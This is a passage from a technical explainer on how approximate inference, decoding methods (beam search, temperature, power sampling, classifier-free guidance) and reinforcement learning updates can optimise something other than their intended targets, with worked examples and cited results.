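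The inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4). With all weights equal to 1, exact inference gets every case right. The approximate routine, a linear programming relaxation, can also give a variable half of one label and half of another. Splitting all three variables this way scores half the value of every pair. On the first input, that is (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5, while the correct answer scores 4, so the routine returns an even split, which does not show which pair should match.

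Changing the weights does not help. For the correct pair to outscore the other pairs on every input, four times any one weight must exceed three times any other. If the first weight is w, the other two must then be more than 0.75w. On the first input, the even split therefore scores more than (4w + 2.25w + 2.25w)/2 = 4.25w, while the correct answer scores 4w. The same calculation applies to the other inputs. The routine still meets its guarantee that the score it finds is never more than 1.5 times the best valid score, but this does not ensure that it finds the right labels, which are what the user needs.

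Heinemann and Globerson (2012), in *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations*, found a related limit for belief propagation, whose stable results are local optima of a function called the Bethe approximation. The output of the approximation can jump as the parameters change, as if the routine in the one-parameter example went straight from 3 to 5. If the data average is 4, training can at best find the parameters at the jump, where 3 and 5 are equally good answers but neither matches the data. This problem remains even if the routine finds the exact optimum of the approximation.

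They derive a condition under which such a failure is certain. If each variable is on half the time and all linked pairs agree equally often, the condition simplifies to

share of time that linked pairs agree > 1/(2 − V/E)

where V is the number of variables and E the number of links. Independent variables agree half the time. On a 3 × 3 grid whose opposite edges are joined, there are 9 variables and 18 links, so no parameters reproduce the data if neighbours agree more than two-thirds of the time. If 101 variables are all linked to each other, the limit is about 50.5 per cent, so even a slight tendency to agree is too much. For a single loop, V equals E and the limit is 100 per cent, so the condition never applies.

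Heinemann and Globerson cite earlier work in which the Bethe approximation estimated probabilities more accurately than convex alternatives over a wide range of settings, and they do not conclude that engineers should avoid it. The convex methods match the data averages, but some of their other predictions can still be inaccurate.

### When training moves the wrong way

Training may move away from suitable parameters even when they exist. Suppose the routine in the one-parameter example returned 6 − 0.4θ. At θ = 5, the output would be 4, as required. But if θ starts at 4, the output is 4.4, which is too high, so the update lowers θ. This raises the output further, and θ keeps falling.

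Kulesza and Pereira constructed a case like this for belief propagation. Four linked variables must all be −1 or all be +1. Two numbers, α and β, measure the evidence for +1, and the exact answer is the sign of α + β. Because of a loop in the network, belief propagation returns the sign of α + 1.089β instead. The training set has two examples:

- In the first, α = w₁ and β = 0.95w₂, and the correct answer is −1.
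- In the second, α = w₂ and β = 0.95w₁, and the correct answer is +1.

Weights of (1, −1) make belief propagation right on both examples. The perceptron learning rule changes the weights after each mistake, in the direction that would correct the answer if inference were exact. When the weights start at (0, 0), belief propagation gets both examples wrong on every pass, and the two corrections add up to (−0.05, +0.05) per pass. After 20 passes the weights are (−1, 1), where exact inference would get both examples right but belief propagation still gets both wrong. Every later pass moves the weights further in the same direction. A slow search over a grid of weights would find a solution, so the failure comes from combining this learning rule with this inference routine.

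Training can therefore compensate for an inference error only if some parameters give the right output and the updates move the output towards it. Predictions benefit only if the deployed system also uses the same routine, on cases where its error is similar to the error in training. These conditions matter more than the size of the error. In the triangle example, learning is impossible even though the score is at most 50 per cent too high, while a routine that returned a tenth of the correct mean would cause no error in the average prediction.

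Some combinations of training method and approximate inference have proven guarantees. A linear programming relaxation is the same as exact inference over a larger set of answers that includes fractional ones. Kulesza and Pereira show that a perceptron trained with this relaxation makes a limited number of mistakes, provided some set of weights scores every correct answer above all alternatives in the larger set by a fixed margin. In *Learning Mixtures of Submodular Shells with Application to Document Summarization*, Lin and Bilmes (2012) prove a bound on the expected loss for a program that builds summaries greedily, one sentence at a time. Their bound covers training and inference together and relies on a scoring rule in which a sentence adds less value as the summary grows.

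### Contrastive divergence

Programs can also estimate the model average with MCMC, but every update then needs chains long enough to reach the model's distribution. Geoffrey Hinton introduced contrastive divergence in 2002 to avoid running such long chains. It starts the chains at the training examples and runs them for only a few steps, often just one. The update is the average of φ in the data minus its average over the chains' final states.

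A common use is training the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units in which "visible" units hold the data, "hidden" units represent patterns in it, and every link joins a visible unit to a hidden one. The program sets the visible units to a training example, samples values for the hidden units, uses those to sample new values for the visible units (the reconstruction), and then updates the hidden units again. If a visible unit and a hidden unit are on together more often with the data than with the reconstruction, the program raises the weight between them.

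Stopping the chain early does not always shift the result. In the one-parameter example, suppose each step of the chain moves, on average, 80 per cent of the way to θ. A chain that starts at the data, with mean 4, has a mean of 4 + 0.8(θ − 4) after one step, so the update is proportional to 0.8(4 − θ), which is zero only at the correct value, θ = 4. More generally, if some parameters reproduce the data distribution exactly, the chain run with those parameters leaves the distribution unchanged, so the expected update is zero. Real models rarely match the data so well, so training may settle away from the maximum-likelihood parameters. *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (Yuille, 2004) gives conditions under which the method is certain to reach the optimal solution.

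Hinton justified the method as approximate descent on the difference between two KL divergences, KL(data, model) − KL(data after a few steps, model). The exact gradient of this difference includes a term hard to calculate. He dropped this term because simulations suggested that it was small and seldom opposed the rest of the gradient. That left open whether the remaining update was the gradient of some other function.

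Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, answered that it was not. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, prove this for the one-step method in restricted Boltzmann machines. A model with just two parameters can illustrate how an update fails to be a gradient. Let the probability of two numbers x₁ and x₂ be proportional to

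exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + x₁x₂/2 − x₁²/2 − x₂²/2)

One step of the chain draws a new x₁, whose average is b₁ + x₂/2, and then a new x₂, whose average is b₂ plus half the new x₁. If the data means are m₁ and m₂, the average updates are proportional to

change in b₁: m₁ − m₂/2 − b₁

change in b₂: 3m₂/4 − b₁/2 − b₂

No function has these two slopes. For a smooth function, the first slope would change with b₂ at the same rate as the second changes with b₁, because both rates would be the same second derivative. Here the first slope doesn't depend on b₂, while the second falls by half a unit for each unit increase in b₁. With small steps, training still settles at b₁ = m₁ − m₂/2 and b₂ = m₂ − m₁/2, which are exactly the maximum-likelihood values.

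In these cases, contrastive divergence does not optimise any function, whereas Smith and colleagues could describe the average effect of the gradient noise they analysed with a modified loss. An engineer therefore can't assume that every small step improves some score, or that training will settle. Sutskever and Tieleman constructed a penalty that, when added to the updates, makes the method cycle forever. They also proved that, for a large class of penalties, there is at least one point where the updates balance, although training may not reach it. But for a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, a suitable one-step chain does give the gradient of a known function, the pseudo-likelihood, which scores each variable's probability given the true values of the others.

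Another disadvantage of starting at the data is that a few steps would never reach a region far from every training example. A model could give half its probability to such a region, and the updates would not correct it. Persistent contrastive divergence continues its chains from one update to the next instead of restarting them at the data, with the aim of sampling from almost exactly the model's distribution. Tieleman reports in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient* that this method did better than the standard one and was equally fast. The persistent method can still give wrong averages if the parameters change faster than the chains can follow.

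### Good images from unfinished chains

The starting point of a short chain can determine what a model learns. Suppose the chain in the one-parameter example starts at 0 instead of at the data. Its mean after one step is 0.8θ, the same as in the flawed routine from the beginning of the section, so training settles at θ = 5. Samples from the trained model have the correct mean of 4 after one step, but their mean is 4.8 after two steps and approaches 5 after many. Running the chain longer brings the samples closer to the model's distribution but further from the data.

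Nijkamp and colleagues reported this effect in 2019 for energy-based models of images. In these models, a neural network assigns each image a number called its energy, and images with lower energy are more probable. To draw a sample, the program starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts their values slightly to lower the energy, with some added noise. It runs the same small number of steps throughout training and updates the network as if those steps were enough to produce samples from the model's distribution.

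The resulting short chains produced realistic images, but longer chains from the same networks produced images that differed greatly from the training pictures. The energy function therefore did not describe the distribution of real images. Nijkamp and colleagues proposed treating the short chain itself as the model, since it turns random noise into images in a fixed number of steps. This is adequate for generating images, but using the energy to judge how probable an image is may give misleading answers.

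By carefully tuning the noise in the sampler, they also trained networks whose long chains stayed realistic, but they found this much harder. Someone who looks only at short chains can't tell the two kinds of network apart.

### Remedies and their costs

If a model will make its predictions through an approximate routine, an engineer can train it directly on the accuracy of those predictions. The program runs the routine, compares its output with the correct answers, and calculates how a change in each parameter would alter the output. Domke (2012) tested this in *Learning Convex Inference of Marginals* on handwritten digits with random values in some pixels. The table gives the percentage of pixels that each method restored wrongly. With "30% noise", each pixel had a 30 per cent chance of receiving a random value.

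| Training | Prediction | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-likelihood | Mean-field | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Belief propagation | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Mean-field | Mean-field | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Belief propagation | Belief propagation | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy of predictions (log loss) | Same routine | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Pseudo-likelihood training uses no inference routine, so the parameters cannot adjust to the errors of the routine used later for prediction. This method did worst, which fits Wainwright's argument for using the same approximation in training and prediction. Training with a loss on the predictions did best, but Domke also gave that method a more flexible inference routine, so the loss may not explain the whole gain.

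However, the program learns only to map inputs to a prediction for each pixel. It does not learn the joint distribution of the pixels, so it can't reliably give the probability that two pixels are both white, for example.

Running the routine until it converges at every training step can also be slow. Domke (2013), in *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference*, therefore stops it after a fixed number of updates and trains the parameters to give good predictions at that point, which was much faster. But the parameters then depend on the stopping point, as in the short-chain models, so an engineer who later runs the routine for longer should retrain the model or at least test it again.

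Another remedy is to choose a model for which exact inference is feasible. In handwriting recognition, a program can calculate exact probabilities if each letter depends only on the few letters before it. However, using the previous three letters requires tracking 26³ = 17,576 combinations at each position, and using fewer may miss useful patterns.

Steinhardt and Liang (2015) reduce this problem in *Reified Context Models* by choosing what to remember separately for each input. Their program keeps a few detailed histories that look probable and groups all the others into broader categories. Inference within the resulting model is exact, and every possible word retains some probability. The program can still choose histories poorly, which makes its predictions less accurate.

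Steinhardt and Liang compared their method with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial words and discards the rest. With ten histories or ten partial words at each position, the two had similar overall accuracy, 88.5 per cent for their method and 87.1 per cent for beam search. But their method's confidence was a better guide to which answers were correct. When the program could leave words to a person but had to be right on 99 per cent of those it answered, beam search could answer only 16 per cent of all the words, while their method could answer 82 per cent. A beam of 200 partial words, used as a stand-in for exact inference, could answer 86 per cent.

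## What temperature, beam search and guidance sample from

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities along that text. The simplest decoding method draws each token with the probability the model gives it, so it samples texts exactly from the model's distribution. Engineers often want something else, such as the most probable text or a random text from a distribution that favours probable texts more strongly. Finding either exactly usually takes too much computation, and the common shortcuts can give results quite different from the exact ones.

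### The empty translation

For years, the standard aim in machine translation was to output the translation with the highest probability under the model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token outputs than atoms in the observable universe, so programs used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial translations at each step. Beam search that keeps only one is the same as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

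Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation exactly. Every added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program starts with the translation from beam search, then works through the alternatives, abandoning each one as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This is too slow for practical use, but they ran it on a test set of 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German.

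| Search | BLEU | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. They distinguish search errors, where the program misses the most probable output, from model errors, where the model gives a bad output the highest probability. In this case, search errors kept the model errors from reaching users. Other researchers had already noticed that wide beams gave shorter translations, but nobody had been able to count the search errors. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the most probable output for 53.6 per cent of sentences.

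An empty output can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002, so the empty output is 44 times as probable. A ten-token translation with the same probability per token would have a probability of 0.028, making it 28 times as probable as the empty output. Long sentences were also worse affected in the experiment, where the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

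Forbidding very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were only slightly longer than that minimum. But when they fixed the length to that of the beam search translation, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU on the part of the test set where they could run the comparison. Search errors therefore hardly affected quality at a given length. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability of each translation by its length. This gave outputs of about the right length, but exact search with this rule scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

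### Whether the most probable text matters

Eikema and Aziz replied in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the most probable output is a poor way to judge a model. In the earlier example of 100 tosses of a biased coin, the all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads, so one of them turns up in 8 per cent of attempts, while the all-heads sequence practically never does.

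The same applies to the empty translation. In the calculation above, only one random draw in a thousand would be empty. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, reports that Eikema and Aziz found random samples from translation models to be closer than beam search output to human translations, both in length and in the frequency of short word sequences. They concluded that the fault lies largely in searching for the most probable output.

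The thesis accepts that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but it investigates what causes bad modes and how searching for probable texts might still be useful. There is good evidence that training affects how often bad modes occur. In *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), Yan, Meng and colleagues repeated the exact search with several English–German models. With standard training, the most probable output was empty for 64.7 per cent of sentences. The figure was 34.9 per cent without label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to leave a little probability for every token, including the end marker. It fell to 0.9 per cent when the training data also included translations produced by a model.

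An empty mode is therefore avoidable even when outputs are long, unlike the all-heads mode of a coin biased towards heads. But a model whose modes are rarely empty can still have serious faults. Yan and colleagues also looked at the ten most probable translations of each sentence and found that state-of-the-art models ranked them by quality about as well as chance.

### Repetition and the unreliable tail

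Holtzman and colleagues argued in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that searching for probable text and plain sampling both work badly for stories and other open-ended text. Beam search produced generic text and got stuck in loops. Plain sampling sometimes picked very improbable tokens, for which the model's probabilities are unreliable. One sample contained an invented bird species, the "umidauda".

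Even a small unreliable tail can spoil a long text. If 1 per cent of the probability at each step goes to tokens that would derail the text, only 0.7 per cent of 500-token texts contain none of them. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. This is the kind of cut-off already described for Anthropic's Claude models.

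Truncation moves the output far from the model's distribution. In this calculation, removing only 1 per cent of the probability at each step rules out 99.3 per cent of the texts that plain sampling would produce. This departure is intentional, because the designers don't trust the tail of the model's distribution.

The cause of the loops is less clear. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the loops were strongly correlated with repetition in the training data. The loops became much rarer when the researchers made the model ignore some repeated words during training.

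More recent models still repeat themselves in some conditions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters that was not trained to follow instructions. They used a fairly low temperature and nucleus sampling, yet 6.7 per cent of its answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition ended in repetition. This result is little guide to how often a large commercial chat model would repeat itself.

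The advice against greedy decoding does not apply to mathematics in the same way. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, greedy decoding solved 71.8 per cent with this model and sampling solved 71.1 per cent. With a model twice the size, greedy decoding solved 74.6 per cent and sampling solved 76.0 per cent. Variety matters less in solving a problem with one right answer than in writing a story, and a loop reduces accuracy only if it starts before the model has given its answer.

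### Low temperature does not sharpen whole texts

Temperature is the most familiar setting for making a model's output less random. At temperature τ, the program raises each next token's probability to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to one, and samples from them. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding, which would always give the same answer if the computer's arithmetic were exactly reproducible.

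It is tempting to think that this does the same to the probabilities of whole texts. Sharpening whole texts would mean sampling each text x with probability

p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where α = 1/τ and the sum covers every possible text x′. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution and prove that low temperature does not sample from it.

Suppose a model writes two-letter texts, with probabilities of 0.45 for "ab", 0.275 for "ba" and 0.275 for "bb". The first letter is "a" with probability 0.45 and "b" with probability 0.55. Sampling each letter at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so "a" comes first 40 per cent of the time. If the program squares the probabilities of whole texts instead, "ab" gets 0.2025 and the other two get 0.0756 each, so after rescaling "a" comes first 57 per cent of the time.

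| Text | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Whole texts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45.0% | 40.1% | 57.2% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| bb | 27.5% | 30.0% | 21.4% |

Lowering the temperature has made the most probable text, "ab", less probable. At temperature zero, the program always starts with "b", so it never writes "ab".

To see the general reason, take any point in a text and a possible next token v. Under the power distribution, the weight of v before rescaling is

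p(v)^α · S(v), with S(v) = Σ p(continuation given v)^α

where the sum covers every way in which the text could continue after v. Low temperature uses only the first factor. The two methods therefore agree only if S(v) is the same for all tokens that could come next, as it is for a fixed number of independent coin tosses. S(v) equals 1 when a single continuation is certain and gets smaller as the probability spreads over more continuations. In the example, S is 1 after "a" and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b".

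So the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few probable continuations over tokens that lead to many improbable ones. Karan and Du argue that this should help with reasoning, where an attractive early step can lead to a dead end. But calculating S(v) means summing over all possible continuations, which is impossible for texts of realistic length.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du therefore use a form of MCMC called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a first block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α. It then picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

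min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)])

where q(new) is the probability of writing the new version when starting from the old one, and q(old) is the probability of the reverse change. Otherwise it keeps the old version. After ten such attempts it adds another block, and continues in this way until the answer is complete. The rule needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the sum over all texts cancels. The division by q corrects for the fact that the method of rewriting produces some texts more often than others.

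In the two-letter example, suppose the program writes at temperature 0.5 and always rewrites both letters. With the correction, it accepts every move from a text beginning with "b" to "ab", but only half of the moves in the other direction. The share of "ab" rises from 40 per cent before any rewriting to 52 per cent after one attempt and 56 per cent after two, then settles at the correct 57 per cent.

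Karan and Du set α to 4 and tested the method on three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
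| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. But most of the improvement over plain sampling came from the lower temperature, which added 19.4 points on MATH500. The chain of rewrites added another 5.8 points and needed nearly nine times as many tokens for an answer of average length.

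Power sampling's largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning is 59.8 points, on HumanEval with the model Phi-3.5-mini. This gap reflects the training run more than it reflects power sampling. The run used mathematics problems and lowered the model's programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent. With the original model, low temperature alone raised the score to 58.5 per cent, and power sampling raised it to 73.2 per cent.

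Zhang and colleagues applied the same sampler to newer models, with the same α and the same number of attempts per block. They compared it with sampling at temperature 0.6 and a nucleus of 95 per cent, which is closer to Karan and Du's low-temperature sampling than to plain sampling. On MATH500, power sampling improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models, while reinforcement learning improved each by about 13 points. Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on the harder AIME problems.

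| Model and test | Greedy | Standard sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Each test has only 30 problems, and the greedy figures come from a single run, so one problem changes a score in that column by 3.3 points. The increase in failed answers is clearer. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

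The repetition may occur because the sampler compares partial answers of about the same length. Once a loop has started, each repeated token might have a probability of 0.99, so 500 of them have a combined probability of 0.0066. If each token of new reasoning has a probability of 0.7, the combined probability of 500 is about 10⁻⁷⁷. A sampler that favours probable text would then rarely leave the loop.

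The two studies also found different effects on variety. Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more problems than standard sampling when the model had several attempts at each, though the two methods converged at large numbers of attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500. Power sampling solved 400 of them at least once, and standard sampling solved 408. They conclude that power sampling's higher average accuracy comes mainly from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve.

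### Is the target or the chain at fault?

These disappointing results could mean that the power distribution is a bad target, or that the chain is still far from it after ten attempts per block. A few attempts were enough in the two-letter example, but long texts are much harder. If a new version's log-weight, after the correction for q, is 10 units below the current version's, the program accepts it about once in 22,000 attempts, so the chain can stay with one version for a very long time. The AIME experiments also allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks. Equal blocks would be 512 tokens long instead of 192, with no more attempts per block.

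In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that the samplers do not converge. They ran the chain for 400 steps and found that it increasingly got stuck on high-probability texts as α rose. It behaved much like a simple search that accepts a new version whenever it is more probable.

They found a similar problem with a faster method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which writes many versions at once. It weights each version to correct for the difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution, and periodically copies versions with large weights and drops those with small ones. In a run with 64 versions, the weights were so uneven after 64 tokens that the set was equivalent to only about eight equally weighted versions. By the end, the 64 versions had only six distinct beginnings among them.

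A cruder method that did not try to sample the power distribution did almost as well. Every 64 tokens, it kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 per cent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 70.6 per cent for Power-SMC and 63.1 per cent for low temperature. Most of the gain from Power-SMC therefore seems to come from selecting probable texts. Talwar and colleagues did not include Karan and Du's chain in this comparison, so the same conclusion about the chain rests on its behaviour in the 400-step runs.

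To test the target itself, they trained models to produce the power distribution directly. The training minimises KL(model, target), where the target is the power distribution with α = 4. The results varied from model to model:

- For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, accuracy on MATH500 was 78.4 per cent, compared with 75.4 at low temperature and 76.9 with Power-SMC. On GPQA it rose from 35.1 per cent at low temperature to 41.0.
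- For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it was 43.6 per cent on MATH500, between low temperature at 41.7 and Power-SMC at 46.6. On GPQA it was no better than low temperature.
- For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed to overly short answers, and Talwar and colleagues report no accuracy.

This collapse resembles the empty translations, and the earlier numbers show how it can happen. Suppose the empty output has a probability of 0.001, and the rest is divided equally among about 44,000 good translations. With α = 4, the empty output has a weight of 10⁻¹² and the good translations have a combined weight of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the power distribution gives the empty output a probability of 99 per cent. A temperature of 0.25 would instead make the empty output even less likely, because it would shrink the already small probability of ending the text at the first step.

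For a model like this, the problem is the target, and a sampler gives useful answers only because it does not reach that target. Talwar and colleagues make the same point about their base model. Models trained on complete chat answers seem less vulnerable, probably because they have learned better when an answer should end.

Their test is also approximate. KL(model, target) can stay fairly low when the model covers only some of the texts that the target covers, just as the single bell curve covered only one of two peaks in the section on variational inference. The training loss also contains an unknown constant, so it can be used to tell whether a model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is. The disappointing result for Phi therefore doesn't prove that an exact sample from the target would do equally badly.

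Even an exact sampler for the power distribution could make some uses of a model worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies majority voting, in which a program generates several solutions and picks the most common answer. Suppose three solutions, each with a probability of 0.10, lead to the right answer. One solution with a probability of 0.14 leads to a wrong answer, and 56 others, with a probability of 0.01 each, all lead to different wrong answers. A vote among many samples would pick the right answer, with 30 per cent of the votes. With α = 4, the right answer's share rises to 44 per cent, but the leading wrong answer's rises from 14 to 56 per cent, so the wrong answer wins.

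Yang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They generated eight solutions per problem and gave each a vote proportional to p³, which turns samples from the model into an estimate of the power distribution with α = 4. This weighting lowered the score, compared with equal votes, in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems.

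Eight samples are too few for a good estimate of the power distribution, since one solution can easily receive nearly all the weight. Some of the loss may therefore come from the estimate rather than the target. Yang and colleagues checked this on 1,118 questions with a different model, where weighted voting and repeated sampling with Power-SMC gave the same answer in 99.6 per cent of cases. But Power-SMC is also an approximation, and accuracy on those questions was about 91 per cent, so the two methods were unlikely to disagree on many of them.

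Another way to compare the two explanations is to change the target and keep the chain. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, added a term to the target that favours texts for which the model's layers settle on the next token late. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary power sampling in all 12 combinations of model and test, by a median of about 4 points. If the number of attempts were the only limit, this change should make little difference. The result suggests that the probability of a text is not the best score for a sampler to follow, even when the chain doesn't converge.

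### Guidance in image generation

Programs that generate images from captions use a similar shortcut. A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest, and the program changes the image in that direction.

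Images made like this often match the caption only loosely, so most programs use classifier-free guidance. The network runs twice at each step, once with the caption and once without, and the program combines the results:

guided direction = γ · (direction with caption) + (1 − γ) · (direction without caption)

With γ = 1, this is ordinary generation from the caption. A larger γ exaggerates whatever the caption changes. According to the usual explanation, guidance samples an image x for a caption c with a probability proportional to

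p(x given c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

which is a sharpened distribution like the one for whole texts. In 2024, Bradley and Nakkiran showed that this explanation is wrong.

The formula gives the right direction for images without noise. But a noisy image could have come from many clean ones, so its probability is a sum over all of them. The program sharpens after this sum, while the usual explanation would be correct only if it sharpened first and added noise afterwards. Similarly, low temperature differs from whole-text sharpening because a token's probability is a sum over all the texts that could follow it.

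The difference can be calculated exactly if each image is a single number. Suppose the numbers follow a bell curve centered on zero, with variance 1 with a caption and variance 2 without one. With γ = 3, the sharpened distribution has variance 1/(3/1 − 2/2) = 0.5. Adding noise with variance 1 should raise this to 1.5. But the same noise raises the two original variances to 2 and 3, so the guided direction belongs to a bell curve with variance 1/(3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2. The program therefore follows the wrong distribution while removing noise, and these errors affect the final result.

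One standard way to remove the noise is deterministic after the random start, and the other adds a little fresh noise at each step. In this example, with very small steps and very strong initial noise, the deterministic method ends with a variance of 2^(1−γ), and the random method ends with (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1).

| γ | Sharpened distribution | Deterministic method | Random method |
|---|---|---|---|
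| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Without guidance, both methods sample the correct distribution. With guidance, their distributions differ from the sharpened distribution and from each other, and the gap grows with γ. Smaller steps would not help, since the formulas already assume the smallest possible steps.

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain that, in the limit of small steps, the random method alternates between removing noise as if there were no guidance and taking a short MCMC step towards a sharpened distribution for the current noise level. The noise level then changes before the chain can converge. In this example, using the sharpened distribution to predict the variance of the outputs at γ = 3 would give twice the variance that the deterministic method produces. The difference may not matter to someone who chooses γ by looking at the pictures.

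## What reinforcement learning updates optimise in practice

Decoding and guidance change how a program samples from a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities. The reward is a number that scores what the system did, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token. The usual objective is the policy's average reward.

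The reward often comes from a game, a human judge or an answer checker, so a program can't calculate how it would change with the model's weights. It can, however, calculate how the probability of an output changes with them. If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and R(y) is the reward for y, then

gradient of the average reward = average over π of [ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

A program estimates the policy gradient by sampling outputs and raising the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over outputs y sampled from the policy π. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and the program lowers the probability of sampled outputs with a negative advantage.

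Most programs alter this formula to save computation or to keep training stable, and some of the alterations change what training optimises.

### Noisy estimates of the best action

Q-learning does without the policy gradient. It estimates how much future reward each action leads to and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Let Q(s, a) be the estimate for action a in situation, or state, s. When the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

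r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers all actions a′ in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Taking the maximum of noisy value estimates biases the result upward. Suppose the new state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The highest averages 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors from any source can cause this bias, including a noisy environment or a neural network that fits the values imperfectly.

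The bias also accumulates, because each inflated estimate enters the updates for earlier states. If every state offers ten such actions, every reward is 0 and every estimate carries a fresh error of the same size, the average estimate m settles where m = γ(m + 1.54). With γ = 0.9, m is about 13.9, although every action is worth 0. Underestimates do less damage. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that overestimates are more likely to spread because the program picks the highest value.

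Overestimation changes an agent's choices only when it is uneven, because raising all values by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or enter a state with ten uncertain actions that are really worth 0. If it overestimates that state's value as 1.54, then with γ = 0.9 it values the second option at 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, so it chooses that option and earns nothing. In a small problem, more experience would shrink the errors and correct the choice.

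Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the estimate for the chosen action has no upward bias, and in the example with ten worthless actions it averages exactly 0. When the actions differ in value, the method underestimates the highest value on average. For two actions worth 1 and 0, with the same noise, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimate averages 0.76, because the first set of estimates picks the worse action 24 per cent of the time.

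Double DQN adapts double Q-learning to neural networks without training a second network. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it chooses an action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the target network, an older copy of the current one. The two networks' errors are therefore related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction for overestimation as only partial.

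### An update without an objective
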